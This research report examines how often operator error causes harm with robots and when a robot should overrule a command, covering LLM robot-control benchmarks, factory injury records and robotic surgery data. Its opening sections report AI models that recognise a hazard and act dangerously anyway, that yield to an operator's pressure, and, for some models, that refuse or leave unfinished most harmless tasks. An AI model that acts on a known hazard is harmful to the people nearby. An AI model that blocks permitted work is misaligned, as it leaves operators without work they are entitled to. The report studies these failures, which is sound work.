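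When Alt asked six models in a chat what a robot should do, they chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases. When the models controlled a simulated arm, they chose it in 47%. The increase came from the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend. Sun and colleagues also tested both GPT-6 models, but found that every model in their study refused less often when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so it is unclear why their results differ.

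In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report. In these cases, the models succeeded at Mirsky and Stone's consistency check but failed at the mediation step.

When a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it to comply up to three times without giving new information about the danger. In the chat settings, the models gave way in 10% of the cases they had first refused. When they worked step by step as robot controllers, they gave way in 22%, usually after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original order in only 2 of 220 such cases but gave way to pressure in another 54, while the two GPT models never gave way. A promise to catch a falling robot at least addresses the danger, but "the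 fridge is fine" does not. Alt suggests that robots need rules for what an override must contain, such as explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard.

### Refusing too much

A model can also have a low rate of unsafe actions because it refuses sound commands. Alt gave the models harmless versions of the same tasks, such as one with sterile liquid in place of the Salmonella culture. When controlling robots, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of these tasks unfinished and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. Some of these failures appear to be technical, since 37% of the unfinished tasks followed a failed robot movement. But the GPT models also stopped to ask how to dispose of harmless liquids.

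In another version, the danger remained but there was a safe way to do the job, such as putting a knife on a clear strip of worktop and not in a child's toy box. The table gives the results when the models controlled the robot step by step:

| Model | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
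| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The GPT models avoided harm mostly by not doing the task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest to mediation in Mirsky and Stone's sense, finding the safe route in about half the cases. However, it was also the model that gave in when an operator reassured it and no safe route existed.

Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their harmful commands as a similar harmless one, and models refused 11.9% of the harmless ones on average. Across all 72 models, the rate of obeying harmful commands was not linked to the rate of refusing harmless ones. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions that obeyed fewer harmful commands tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, refused 33.5% of the harmless commands.

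Telling a model to be careful does not reliably make it safer. When Nakao and Takemoto used prompts to remind the 17 least safe models to act responsibly, the models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised one small medical model's refusal rate for harmless commands from 7% to 96%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that safety prompts helped only somewhat and inconsistently, and that they increased wrong refusals, which reached 43.7% for one model on one set of harmless questions about images.

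Training on examples of refusal has given better results. *HazardArena* (2026) tested π0, a vision-language-action model, which produces a robot's movements directly from images and instructions. After training on safe tasks alone, a physical robot completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of matched dangerous ones. With refusals added to the training, it completed 47.4% and 0.4%, respectively. The test covered only five families of tasks, and a robot on a hospital ward will meet many others. The robot also failed more than half of the safe tasks, and *HazardArena* warns that clumsiness can look like refusal when a robot starts a dangerous action but drops the object.

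Newer tests let models do more than obey or refuse. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) examines whether sixteen models can choose between continuing, adapting their behaviour and asking a human for help as a task unfolds, and finds safety deficiencies among them.

Alt designed the tasks in *SayDo* so that one response is clearly right. The tasks leave out cases where the hazard is minor or uncertain, or where the operator is entitled to accept a risk to themselves. Refusal is hardest to justify in those cases, such as when a surgeon cuts close to an artery for a good reason or a wheelchair user would rather risk a bump than wait.

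## What operator error contributes to robot accidents in factories

Industrial robots mostly injure people who come within reach while the machine follows its program. A robot that detected these people and stopped would protect them without overruling anybody. A robot that refuses dangerous commands can prevent an injury only if somebody gives such a command, which appears to be unusual in factories.

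### Injuries in Korea

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) gives the most detailed breakdown of causes, classifying 369 robot injuries in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. All but 14 happened in manufacturing. In 191 cases the worker was trapped or crushed, usually between the robot and something solid, and another 134 cases were collisions. Workers most often injured their hands or fingers (113 cases), followed by the head or face (90) and the neck, shoulder or chest (83).

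About 46% of the accidents happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The accidents during operation rarely happened in normal production. Typically, a worker reached in to remove debris without properly stopping the robot, went to check the products, or was dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved.

The study also sorts the accidents by direct cause, meaning the act or condition that immediately led to the injury:

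| Direct cause | Injuries |
|---|---|
| **Unsafe behaviour** | **237** |
| Access to dangerous places or parts | 148 |
| Excessive action or movement | 63 |
| Random operation by others | 13 |
| Other | 13 |
| **Unsafe conditions** | **132** |
| Maloperation | 35 |
| Troubleshooting | 29 |
| Faulty correction, breakdown or failure | 26 |
| Other | 42 |

These labels do not separate giving a robot the wrong command from being in an unsafe place. "Access to dangerous places" is clearly about where workers were, and "excessive action or movement" appears to describe how they moved. The labels closest to a wrong command are "random operation by others", in which someone else set the robot moving, and "maloperation". Those two labels cover 48 of the 369 injuries, or 13%.

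Lee and colleagues did not calculate this figure, which is inferred from their labels. It may be too high, because they use "maloperation" for robot malfunctions as well as worker errors, or too low, because some people who were troubleshooting may have pressed the wrong button. Even if every case outside the two categories about presence and movement involved a wrong command, the share would still be under half, at 43%.

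Existing safeguards such as interlocked gates also keep the number down, because the injuries they prevent are never reported. The 13% therefore reflects the harm that remains despite the usual safeguards, which a more assertive robot might reduce.

### Deaths during maintenance

Deaths in the United States follow a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths that involved robots in a national census of fatal work injuries. In at least 32 of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

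These jobs are dangerous partly because a robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. Suppose an arm has stopped because dirt on a sensor hides the next part, and a technician walks in and wipes the sensor clean. The controller receives the signal that the part is there, and the arm swings round to pick it up while the technician is in its path. The technician caused the movement, but probably didn't think of wiping a sensor as giving a command. Layne mentions a real accident of this kind, in which a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

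The standard precaution is lockout. The technician disconnects the robot's power, fastens a personal padlock to the switch and keeps the key, so that nobody can restart the machine. Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots. However, a technician sometimes needs the power on to find a fault, and a worker with a production target may be reluctant to take the time for lockout.

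*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, from the technology website Hackaday, recounts three early deaths, including those of Robert Williams and Kenji Urada. In 1979, Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts because the automated inventory system had a fault. A transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. The plant had a procedure for shutting down the robots, but nobody had taught it to him. In 1981, Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. He then accidentally activated the arm, which killed him.

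In 1984, an American die-casting worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot crushed him against a pole. The US public health agency CDC (1985) noted that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger from the pole. It also judged that the barrier was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. Of the three men, only Urada gave the robot a command, and he did so unintentionally.

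### Counts without rates

The number of deaths depends heavily on what counts as a robot. *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017), in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, reports an earlier count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Both counts come from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research institute. Layne used a limited list of keywords and thinks it probably missed some cases. Keyword searches can also pick up unrelated deaths. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, the US workplace safety regulator's list of accidents that match the word "robot", includes an employee who died of natural causes. By either of NIOSH's counts, the United States recorded between one and three robot-related deaths a year.

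*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in reports of severe injuries to the US regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. A fence cannot protect people from a robot that travels across the factory floor, so their safety depends much more on the robot's ability to detect them.

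The largest collection of cases consists mainly of minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips, which produced 30% of the costs. A robot that monitored commands could not prevent a muscle strain from lifting a gripper. In at least 202 of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

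The Ohio study classes 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This label refers to the task, such as assembly, material handling or welding, and many of the claims date from before cobots were common, so the figure does not mean that cobots caused them. Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Neither set of records can show whether cobots are safer than robots behind fences.

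None of these studies gives a rate, such as injuries per million hours of work near robots. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. But they lacked reliable employee numbers for every firm, so they could not tell how much of the fall reflected lower risk. The deaths Layne counted stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in American factories grew at anything like that pace, deaths per robot must have fallen.

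Better evidence on exposure exists for work injuries in general, whether or not a robot caused them. A study of American workplace data from 2005 to 2011, summarised in EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*, estimated that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Robots can therefore injure some people and still make a factory safer, because they take over dangerous tasks. The benefit may not come at once, since Suresh and colleagues cite research in developing countries where injury rates rose in the first years of robot adoption and fell later. The estimate also suggests that injuries could rise if a robot stopped so often that managers gave the heavy lifting back to people.

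### The dispute over "human error"

Unsafe behaviour accounts for 64% of the Korean injuries, but that figure depends on how far investigators trace the causes. If a worker reaches into a running machine, one investigator could record the worker's unsafe behaviour as the cause, while another could record the machine's failure to detect the worker. The figure therefore may not support the common claim that human error causes most industrial accidents.

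Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, looked for both human and robot errors in 262 accident reports, 200 of them from the Korean collection. The most common combination was a worker who had not properly locked out the robot and a robot that could not detect people and stop. Often the worker had also misjudged whether the robot was active, especially when it had appeared inactive beforehand. Guo and colleagues count a missing safety function as a robot error if ISO standards require it, and they attribute all robot errors ultimately to design and management.

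Lee and colleagues also look for causes beyond the worker. They link entry into dangerous areas to heavy workloads, haste and tight delivery deadlines, and they link excessive movement to understaffing, night shifts and fatigue. They think random operation by others can result from vague job descriptions, missing procedures and poor communication. The risk assessments they examined at three Korean electronics manufacturers listed 70 hazards, none of which concerned workers' psychology or job stress.

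Lee and colleagues' figures for root causes are harder to interpret. They attribute 335 accidents to inadequate physical capability, 219 to mental stress and 80 to physical stress. These add up to 634, but there were 369 accidents, so the categories must overlap. For example, a worker on a night shift can be both exhausted and anxious about a deadline. Inadequate physical capability also covers 91% of the accidents, so it does little to distinguish one from another. The links to deadlines and fatigue seem plausible, but they present them as likely explanations and do not show how many accidents each caused.

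Accident reports may overstate the worker's part in accidents. Guo and colleagues note that the reports they studied contained nothing about failures of supervision or management, and too little detail to explain why workers made their errors. A report that omits factors such as production targets or a missing sensor leaves the worker's action as the only recorded cause.

Still, workers in many of these accidents did break a rule that would have protected them. But calling an accident human error does not show an engineer how to prevent the next one. The die-casting worker crossed the rail deliberately, and a sensor that detected anyone beyond it could still have saved him.

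### Errors that damage the product

Injury records leave out operator errors that spoil the product but injure nobody. In *A Human Error Analysis in Human–Robot Interaction Contexts*, Caterino, Rinaldi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot's presence affects how often people make such errors. In virtual reality, 78 engineering students worked on a riveted panel, and half of them shared the workspace with a robot. The students did the task four times. It had six operations, such as removing rivets, smoothing rough edges and applying sealant.

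| Share of operations with an error | With robot | Without robot |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Fourth trial | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| All four trials | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Serious errors only, all four trials | 4.5% | 3.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly in any trial, so the experiment is not good evidence that the robot raised or lowered the error rate. From a qualitative analysis, Caterino and colleagues also report that students with the robot paid more attention but had a worse learning experience. Experienced workers beside a real arm might react differently, because a virtual robot cannot hurt anyone.

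Practice reduced the minor errors but not the serious ones. The researchers classed only faulty smoothing of the edges as serious, because it compromises the quality of the finished product. In the group with the robot, it occurred 11 times in both the first and last trials. In the other group, it occurred 7 times in the first trial and 8 times in the last.

The robot in this experiment did not check the students' work. A robot that did would detect some errors more easily than others. It could use a camera to compare a part's position with the plan, but it would have to measure the surface to detect a badly smoothed edge. Bainbridge's advice to check results instead of steps applies well here, because workers can often fit the parts in more than one order. The robot would rarely need to do more than tell the worker about an error, because there is usually time to correct a misplaced part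 before it leaves the bench.

### Which interventions would have helped

The accidents and errors call for different interventions, and only some of these overrule the operator:

| What happens | Intervention most likely to help | Does it overrule a command? |
|---|---|---|
| A worker reaches into a running cell | The robot detects the person and stops | No |
| A technician mistakes a waiting robot for one that is off | A light shows that the robot may move, and it needs a separate confirmation to resume | No |
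| Someone starts the robot while a colleague is inside | The robot refuses to start | Yes |
| A technician steers the arm toward a person | The robot limits its speed and force | Yes, if the command exceeds the limit |
| A worker fits a part wrongly | The robot reports the error | No |
| A worker falls or strains a muscle | None | No |

Robots that stop for people would address the largest group of injuries. Trapping, crushing and collisions made up 88% of the Korean cases, and a moving robot struck the worker in at least 78% of the American deaths. Even with separation monitoring, robots could not have prevented all of these accidents, because sensors sometimes miss people. A warning alone would often come too late for someone already within the robot's reach.

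Maintenance is the most difficult case for hard limits, because a technician who needs to watch the arm move must work with the gate's protection suspended. The technician therefore needs safeguards that work inside the cell, such as a low speed limit, an enabling switch and sensors that detect where people are. If the job does not require power, lockout is safer than any of these, because it does not depend on the robot detecting anyone.

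The strongest case for a factory robot to overrule its operator is when the operator tells it to start while somebody is in its path. To know that it should refuse, the robot only has to detect the person. Few of the accidents in these studies seem to have been preventable only by a robot that could judge the operator's plan. This could change if factories replace fixed programs with spoken orders, because an order such as "clear the bench" leaves the robot to decide which movements to make.

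## What operator error contributes to harm in surgery and care

Researchers who count surgeons' errors in recordings of robotic operations find many, few of which cause serious harm. Other sources seem to disagree about how much harm operators cause, but they come from groups that don't set out to count surgeons' errors. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), filed mostly by manufacturers, mainly describe faults in the robot. In malpractice lawsuits, injured patients mostly accuse the surgeon.

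### Reports about devices

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed the reports on robots for keyhole surgery that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The 10,624 reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. In 1,557 of the reported events, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient.

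The researchers also read reports of 86 deaths and 410 injuries from 2000 to 2012 to see what the reporters had given as the cause:

| Stated cause | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by surgeon or staff | 6 | 29 |
| Device malfunction | – | 254 |
| Inherent risks of surgery, or patient's history | 53 | 16 |
| Poor positioning of the patient | – | 17 |
| Other | – | 17 |
| No cause given | 27 | 77 |

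Mistakes account for 7% of both the deaths and the injuries. The true share is probably higher, since many reports gave no cause. Poor positioning is also usually an error by the team, even though nobody has given the robot a wrong command. Of the 15 patients who died during the operation, five died after an accidental cut or puncture.

The reporting system captures device faults more readily than operator errors. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that a report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or in which it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied. If a surgeon cuts an artery with an instrument that works perfectly, the manufacturer may never hear of it. The researchers acknowledge that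 people are less likely to report human errors to this database. They also note that the reported rate of injuries and deaths was under 0.1% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%.

Some incidents are never reported to the FDA. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes a study that compared several databases and found eight da Vinci incidents with inadequate reporting, five of which had no FDA report. These are few compared with the 245 deaths and injuries the study found in FDA reports, but the researchers could only identify a missing report if the incident had come to light elsewhere.

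The database misses much operator error, but the reports it does contain could overstate the surgeon's role. A manufacturer that has to explain an injury has a reason to attribute it to the surgeon.

The result also depends on who classifies the reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study of 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynaecology, taken from the same database. It attributed 21% to operator error and 14% to technical failure, and found that the other 65% had no direct connection with the robot. *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States*, which covers fires in all kinds of surgery from 2014 to 2024, also finds that operator error is the most common stated cause. So the database can record human error when an accident draws attention to how somebody used a device.

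Many accidents have more than one cause. In one report, both a malfunction and the surgeon's response to it contributed to a patient's injury. An electronic component failed during heart or lung surgery, and the robot displayed an error it could not recover from. The surgeon decided to hold the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic operation. The procedure became very long, the patient's body cavity lost the gas that keeps it open for the instruments, and the patient was hurt. Alemzadeh and colleagues also list inadequate training in handling such faults as a factor.

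Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million procedures between January 2015 and June 2025. For every 100,000 procedures, there were reports of 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths, 21.8 switches to another surgical technique and 2.1 abandoned operations. These rates do not separate surgeons' errors from other causes. They are lower than the rates for 2000 to 2013, but changes in reporting could explain some of the difference. For instance, reports of broken instruments rose sharply after the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012.

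Reports on hip-replacement robots have the same limitation. Graefe and colleagues analysed 546 events, of which 304 were hardware failures, such as broken handles. None of their main categories covers surgeons' errors. A badly placed hip socket appears as "inaccurate cup placement", whether the surgeon, the plan or the robot was responsible.

### Claims against surgeons

Keenan and colleagues conclude that most malpractice claims over robotic surgery relate to human error rather than device malfunction. Their evidence is 61 American court cases that De Ravin, Sell and colleagues collected from a legal database for *Medical malpractice in robotic surgery* (2022). Judging by the published percentages, 45 of the cases date from 2014 to 2021, and patients alleged negligent surgery in 37 of these, a wrong or missed diagnosis in 21, delayed treatment in 16 and lack of informed consent in 14. One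 lawsuit can contain several allegations.

The allegations were not necessarily true, and the defence won 35 of the 45 cases. A surgeon may still have made an error in a case the defence won, because the court decides whether the care fell below an accepted standard, and even a competent surgeon's hand can slip. The cases are also weak evidence of how often surgeons err, since some patients may sue when there was no error and others may not sue after a real one.

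The allegations are also too vague to show what a robot could have prevented. MDedge's *What's the Verdict?*, a legal commentary for doctors, notes that the specific claim was unclear in many of the cases, and that many allegations, such as misdiagnosis, seem unrelated to the robot. In two of the cases that Keenan and colleagues describe, a patient died of sepsis after a hysterectomy because nobody had noticed a hole in the bowel. A robot might have prevented the hole by refusing the movement that made it, but the records do not describe that movement. By the time the patient fell ill, the surgery was over and the robot had no commands to refuse.

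Another set of lawsuits is even weaker evidence than the review, though it appears to support the same conclusion. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* reports 123 malpractice claims over robotic surgery from 2000 to 2017, only two of which cited device failure. These seem to be the cases that Nik-Ahd, Souders and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic urologic surgery*, found by searching for product liability claims against Intuitive Surgical, da Vinci's manufacturer. If so, they are not malpractice claims against surgeons. A product liability claim can rest on poor warnings instead of device failure, so a claim that doesn't cite device failure doesn't imply that the surgeon was at fault.

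### Reports from hospitals

Hospitals have a broader view than manufacturers, because they can report an accident whether or not a device failed. *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a review of reports to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority since 2005, covers 722 events. Of these, 177 harmed the patient, and 10 of those were fatal. Hospitals filed 131 of the harmful events as complications and 44 as errors.

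| Source | Who reports | Cases | Share involving error or alleged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, injuries | Mostly manufacturers | 410 | 7% |
| *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, harmful events | Hospitals | 177 | 25% |
| De Ravin and colleagues, 2014–2021 | Patients who sue | 45 | 82% |

The share ranges from 7% to 82% depending on who reports, so averaging the three figures would be meaningless. The Pennsylvania figure is perhaps the most informative, since hospitals know about events that involve no faulty device and can file a report without accusing anyone. But hospitals also have to decide what counts as an error, and one might classify an accidental cut as an error while another calls it a complication of a difficult operation.

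### Counting errors on video

All of these records start with a problem that somebody thought worth reporting. Observational clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA) instead uses a recording of the whole operation, including the errors that did no harm.

Observational clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA) adapts techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries. Engineers in those industries try to predict human errors before a system operates, whereas OCHRA identifies them afterwards from unedited video (Tang and Cuschieri, 2020, *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*). Researchers first divide the operation into steps. A trained assessor then watches the recording and notes each error, the instrument involved, the consequence and how the surgeon recovered. The assessor also records the type of error, such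 as too much force, movement in the wrong direction or a missed step.

Tang and Cuschieri reviewed 26 studies that used the method or its predecessor. Across 719 operations, assessors found 7,869 errors with consequences, or about 11 per operation. Few if any of these operations were robotic, and the surgeons were trainees in 69% of the studies.

Errors of execution are common in these studies. In one, a surgeon practising an advanced keyhole technique made 1,321 errors through lapses of concentration and 209 through misjudgement across 20 operations. In a laboratory exercise on gallbladder removal, missing steps, steps in the wrong order and excessive force accounted for 92% of trainees' consequential errors. A robot can limit excessive force by refusing or correcting a command, but when a surgeon forgets a step, there is no command to refuse. The robot would have to warn the surgeon instead,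 and for that it would need information about the procedure.

*The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)* (Gorard, Boal and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to robotic training. Twenty novices practised tasks such as moving rings and tying knots, in simulation or on models with a real da Vinci robot. Execution errors made up 58% to 96% of all errors, depending on the task. The novices made significantly fewer errors by the end of the five-day course, so training can prevent some errors that a robot might otherwise have to block.

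Execution errors in OCHRA differ slightly from slips in Reason's classification. An assessor watching a video of a surgeon cutting in the wrong direction cannot tell whether the surgeon's hand slipped or the surgeon believed the direction was right. The counts therefore do not show how many of these errors a confirmation prompt would have caught.

### Thirty operations for rectal cancer

Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025), in *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, applied OCHRA to 30 of these operations in Britain. The surgeon removes all or part of the rectum and the fatty tissue around it, ideally by following a thin natural plane between layers of tissue. The seven senior surgeons had done a median of 300 robotic operations before, and three trainees also took part under supervision.

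The assessors found 1,540 errors, with a median of 43 per operation. But 1,002 of these were instruments bumping into each other or needles held out of the camera's view, which seldom matter. The other errors had a median of 13 per operation and a range from 3 to 91. The assessors classed 279 of these 538 errors as near misses, 256 as errors with minor consequences and 3 as errors with major consequences.

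Boal and colleagues also report that 82.4% of errors (919 of 1,115) were "pre-errors", their term for near misses and other errors without consequences. This figure comes from the 24 operations assessed under a later classification, and it evidently includes the bumps and out-of-view needles. Near misses made up 52% of the 538 more important errors.

The most common technical errors were rough or inappropriate grasping of tissue (82 cases) and cutting or burning in the wrong plane (78), followed by instrument clashes that had consequences (54) and inappropriate use of the electrical cutting tool when its tip was visible (52). The usual result was slight bleeding (201 cases) or a risk of injury to something nearby (165). Pelvic nerve injuries (15) and significant bleeding (14) were rarer. In more than half the cases, the surgeon corrected the problem within the same part of the task.

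Ten of the 30 patients had a complication within 30 days. Major errors had a statistically significant link with complications (p = 0.031), but there were only three such errors, so a single patient could have changed the result. The total number of errors did not clearly predict complications. The evidence on operating time is confusing because the paper's abstract links severity-weighted errors to longer operations (p = 0.025), while its results section gives the same p value for a link between faster operations and more clashes and out-of-view needles. The researchers tested many relationships, which makes it more likely that some links appeared by chance.

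Studies of other keyhole operations disagree on whether errors are linked to harm. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* cites one that linked the number of errors to blood loss, and another that found no significant difference in errors between patients with and without complications. Boal and colleagues point to a larger study of 176 operations that did find links with patient outcomes. Errors probably do contribute to harm, but counting them all equally hides the few that matter most. In one of the 30 operations, the surgeon had not freed the rectum completely and had to cut and staple it again. The tissue came out in two pieces, and the operation counted as an incomplete removal of the cancer. Yet the statistical analysis found no link between errors and incomplete removal.

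The counts also depend on the assessors. Two trained assessors reviewed 11 of the videos independently, and at first their median agreement on individual errors was only 35%. It rose to 90% after they discussed what should count as an error. Often one of them had missed an error, which is understandable, since a typical video took almost six hours to assess. They also disagreed about borderline cases, such as a surgeon who pulls tissue to the ideal tension and causes a little bleeding.

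### Which errors a robot could have blocked

The study did not test a robot that intervened. But its list of technical errors, which has 545 entries, gives some idea of what such a robot would have to detect. The groups below are inferred from the study's labels:

| Type of error | Cases | What the robot would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument clashes, or an instrument out of view | 101 (19%) | Where its own instruments and camera are |
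| Too much tension or blunt force | 66 (12%) | The force on the tissue, and how much the tissue can bear |
| Cutting in the wrong plane or direction | 96 (18%) | Where the correct plane is as the tissue moves |
| Rough or inappropriate grasping | 82 (15%) | What the tissue is and how to handle it |
| Wrong use of electrical energy | 58 (11%) | The tissue, the setting and the purpose of the cut |
| Poor view of the tip or the surgical field | 62 (11%) | Whether the surgeon can see enough |
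| Everything else | 80 (15%) | Varies |

Clashes are the easiest to prevent, because a robot can calculate the positions of its own arms without understanding the patient's anatomy. A safety filter could slow two instruments as they approach each other. But most clashes do no harm, and surgeons sometimes bring instruments together deliberately, for example to pass a needle between them.

A force limit would be more useful, but among da Vinci robots only the newest model can measure the force on tissue, and a pull that is safe on one structure may tear another. A single high limit would catch extreme force but miss many smaller errors, while a limit that varied by tissue would depend on the robot identifying the tissue correctly.

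Cutting in the wrong plane may be the most damaging error in a cancer operation, and it is also one of the hardest to block. Soft tissue, unlike bone, changes shape as the surgeon pulls on it, so a boundary drawn on a scan taken before the operation would soon be in the wrong place. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest barriers based on models of the individual patient's anatomy, and real-time feedback about safe paths. For soft tissue, feedback seems more realistic for now, because the surgeon can disregard it when the model is wrong.

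A robot should not stop the surgeon at every error, even if it could detect errors perfectly. A robot that paused at each of the 538 more important errors would have interrupted the surgeon about 18 times per operation on average, while the assessors found only one major error in every ten operations. If it paused only for errors with consequences, it would still have interrupted the surgeon almost nine times per operation, and it would have had to predict which errors those were. A warning or slight resistance would take much less time. A hard limit makes sense only for the rare movements that are very likely to cause serious injury.

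The da Vinci's existing safety stops give some idea of how an interruption can disrupt an operation. The robot stops when it detects certain faults in its own hardware or software. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 536 reports of such system errors. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 231 of these cases, switched to a non-robotic technique in 330 and postponed the operation in 133, and in some cases they did more than one of these. The stops that people report are probably worse than average, and a pause at a virtual boundary should be easier to resolve than a hardware fault. But designers of a robot that refuses commands would have to make sure that a false intervention did not end the operation.

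Some operator errors happen in parts of the work that the console's software cannot influence. Keenan and colleagues report major blood vessel injuries in about 1% to 2% of robotic prostate operations, mostly in a surgeon's first 50 cases. Some of these injuries occur while the team is inserting the tubes for the instruments, before the robot starts to operate. *Patient‐side performance metrics and errors in robotic surgery* lists errors that bedside assistants make in prostate surgery when attaching the robot, during the operation and when removing the robot. The list includes failures of communication as well as technique, and most of these errors would not reach the robot as a command.

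### Robots elsewhere in care

The surgical figures are a poor guide to operator error with robots in pharmacies, rehabilitation clinics and homes, where operators have different training and give different kinds of commands.

When a robot prepares medicines, an operator's error can occur long before it harms anyone. A pharmacist might type a dose ten times too high, or a technician might load the wrong vial. The robot could compare the vial's barcode and weight with the prescription and refuse to continue if they did not match. A refusal would usually delay the medicine by only a few minutes, so a hard limit is more acceptable here than in surgery. But this check would miss a doctor's mistake if the prescribed dose was plausible but wrong for that patient.

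In rehabilitation, a therapist may set a robotic exoskeleton to bend a knee further than the patient can tolerate, or strap it on so that its joints do not line up with the patient's. The robot could limit the force and range of movement, but it would also have to distinguish a patient pushing against it as part of the exercise from one in pain or having a muscle spasm.

To find out how often operator error causes powered wheelchair accidents, researchers would need to know what the user did with the joystick and what was in front of the chair. An accident recorded only as "fell from wheelchair" could have been caused by a slip of the hand, a misjudged kerb or a faulty motor, and only the first two are errors that the chair could prevent by overruling its user.

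## Whether a robot can tell a mistake from a sound decision

Operators give many sound commands for every one that would cause serious harm. A robot that judges commands therefore has far more chances to block a sound command than to stop a harmful one, so most of its interventions can be wrong even if it judges commands accurately.

### Rare errors and false interventions

In a hypothetical case, operators give a robot 10,000 commands, 50 of which are unsafe. The robot catches 95% of the unsafe commands and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones, so it stops about 47 unsafe commands but also blocks 199 safe ones. Although it judges 98% of all commands correctly, about four in five of its interventions block safe commands.

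Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a command would cause harm, H the cost of the harm and B the cost of blocking a sound command. Obeying costs p × H on average. Blocking costs (1 − p) × B, if a justified block prevents the harm and costs nothing itself. The robot should therefore intervene when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

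p > B / (B + H)

In the example, a command that the detector flags has a 19% probability of being unsafe (47.5 out of 246.5). Suppose the harm costs 100 units. If a wrong block costs 1 unit, as it might when a cobot pauses for a few seconds, the detector prevents far more harm than it causes. If a wrong block costs 50 units, as it might when a surgeon has to stop a bleed and the instrument will not move, the same detector does more damage than having no detector at all:

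| | Wrong block costs 1 | Wrong block costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm needed to justify blocking | 1% | 33% |
| Harm prevented | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Cost of false interventions | 199 | 9,950 |
| Net effect | +4,551 | −5,200 |

Engineers could make the surgical detector worth using by reducing its false interventions from 2% of safe commands to less than 1%, or by switching it on only at dangerous moments. If 1 in 20 commands during a difficult step were unsafe, a flagged command would have a 71% chance of being unsafe, well above the 33% needed. A warning needs less certainty than a block because a false warning usually does less harm.

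The rule is only as good as the robot's estimate of p, which requires evidence about what the operator is trying to do as well as about the danger.

### Inferring the intended command

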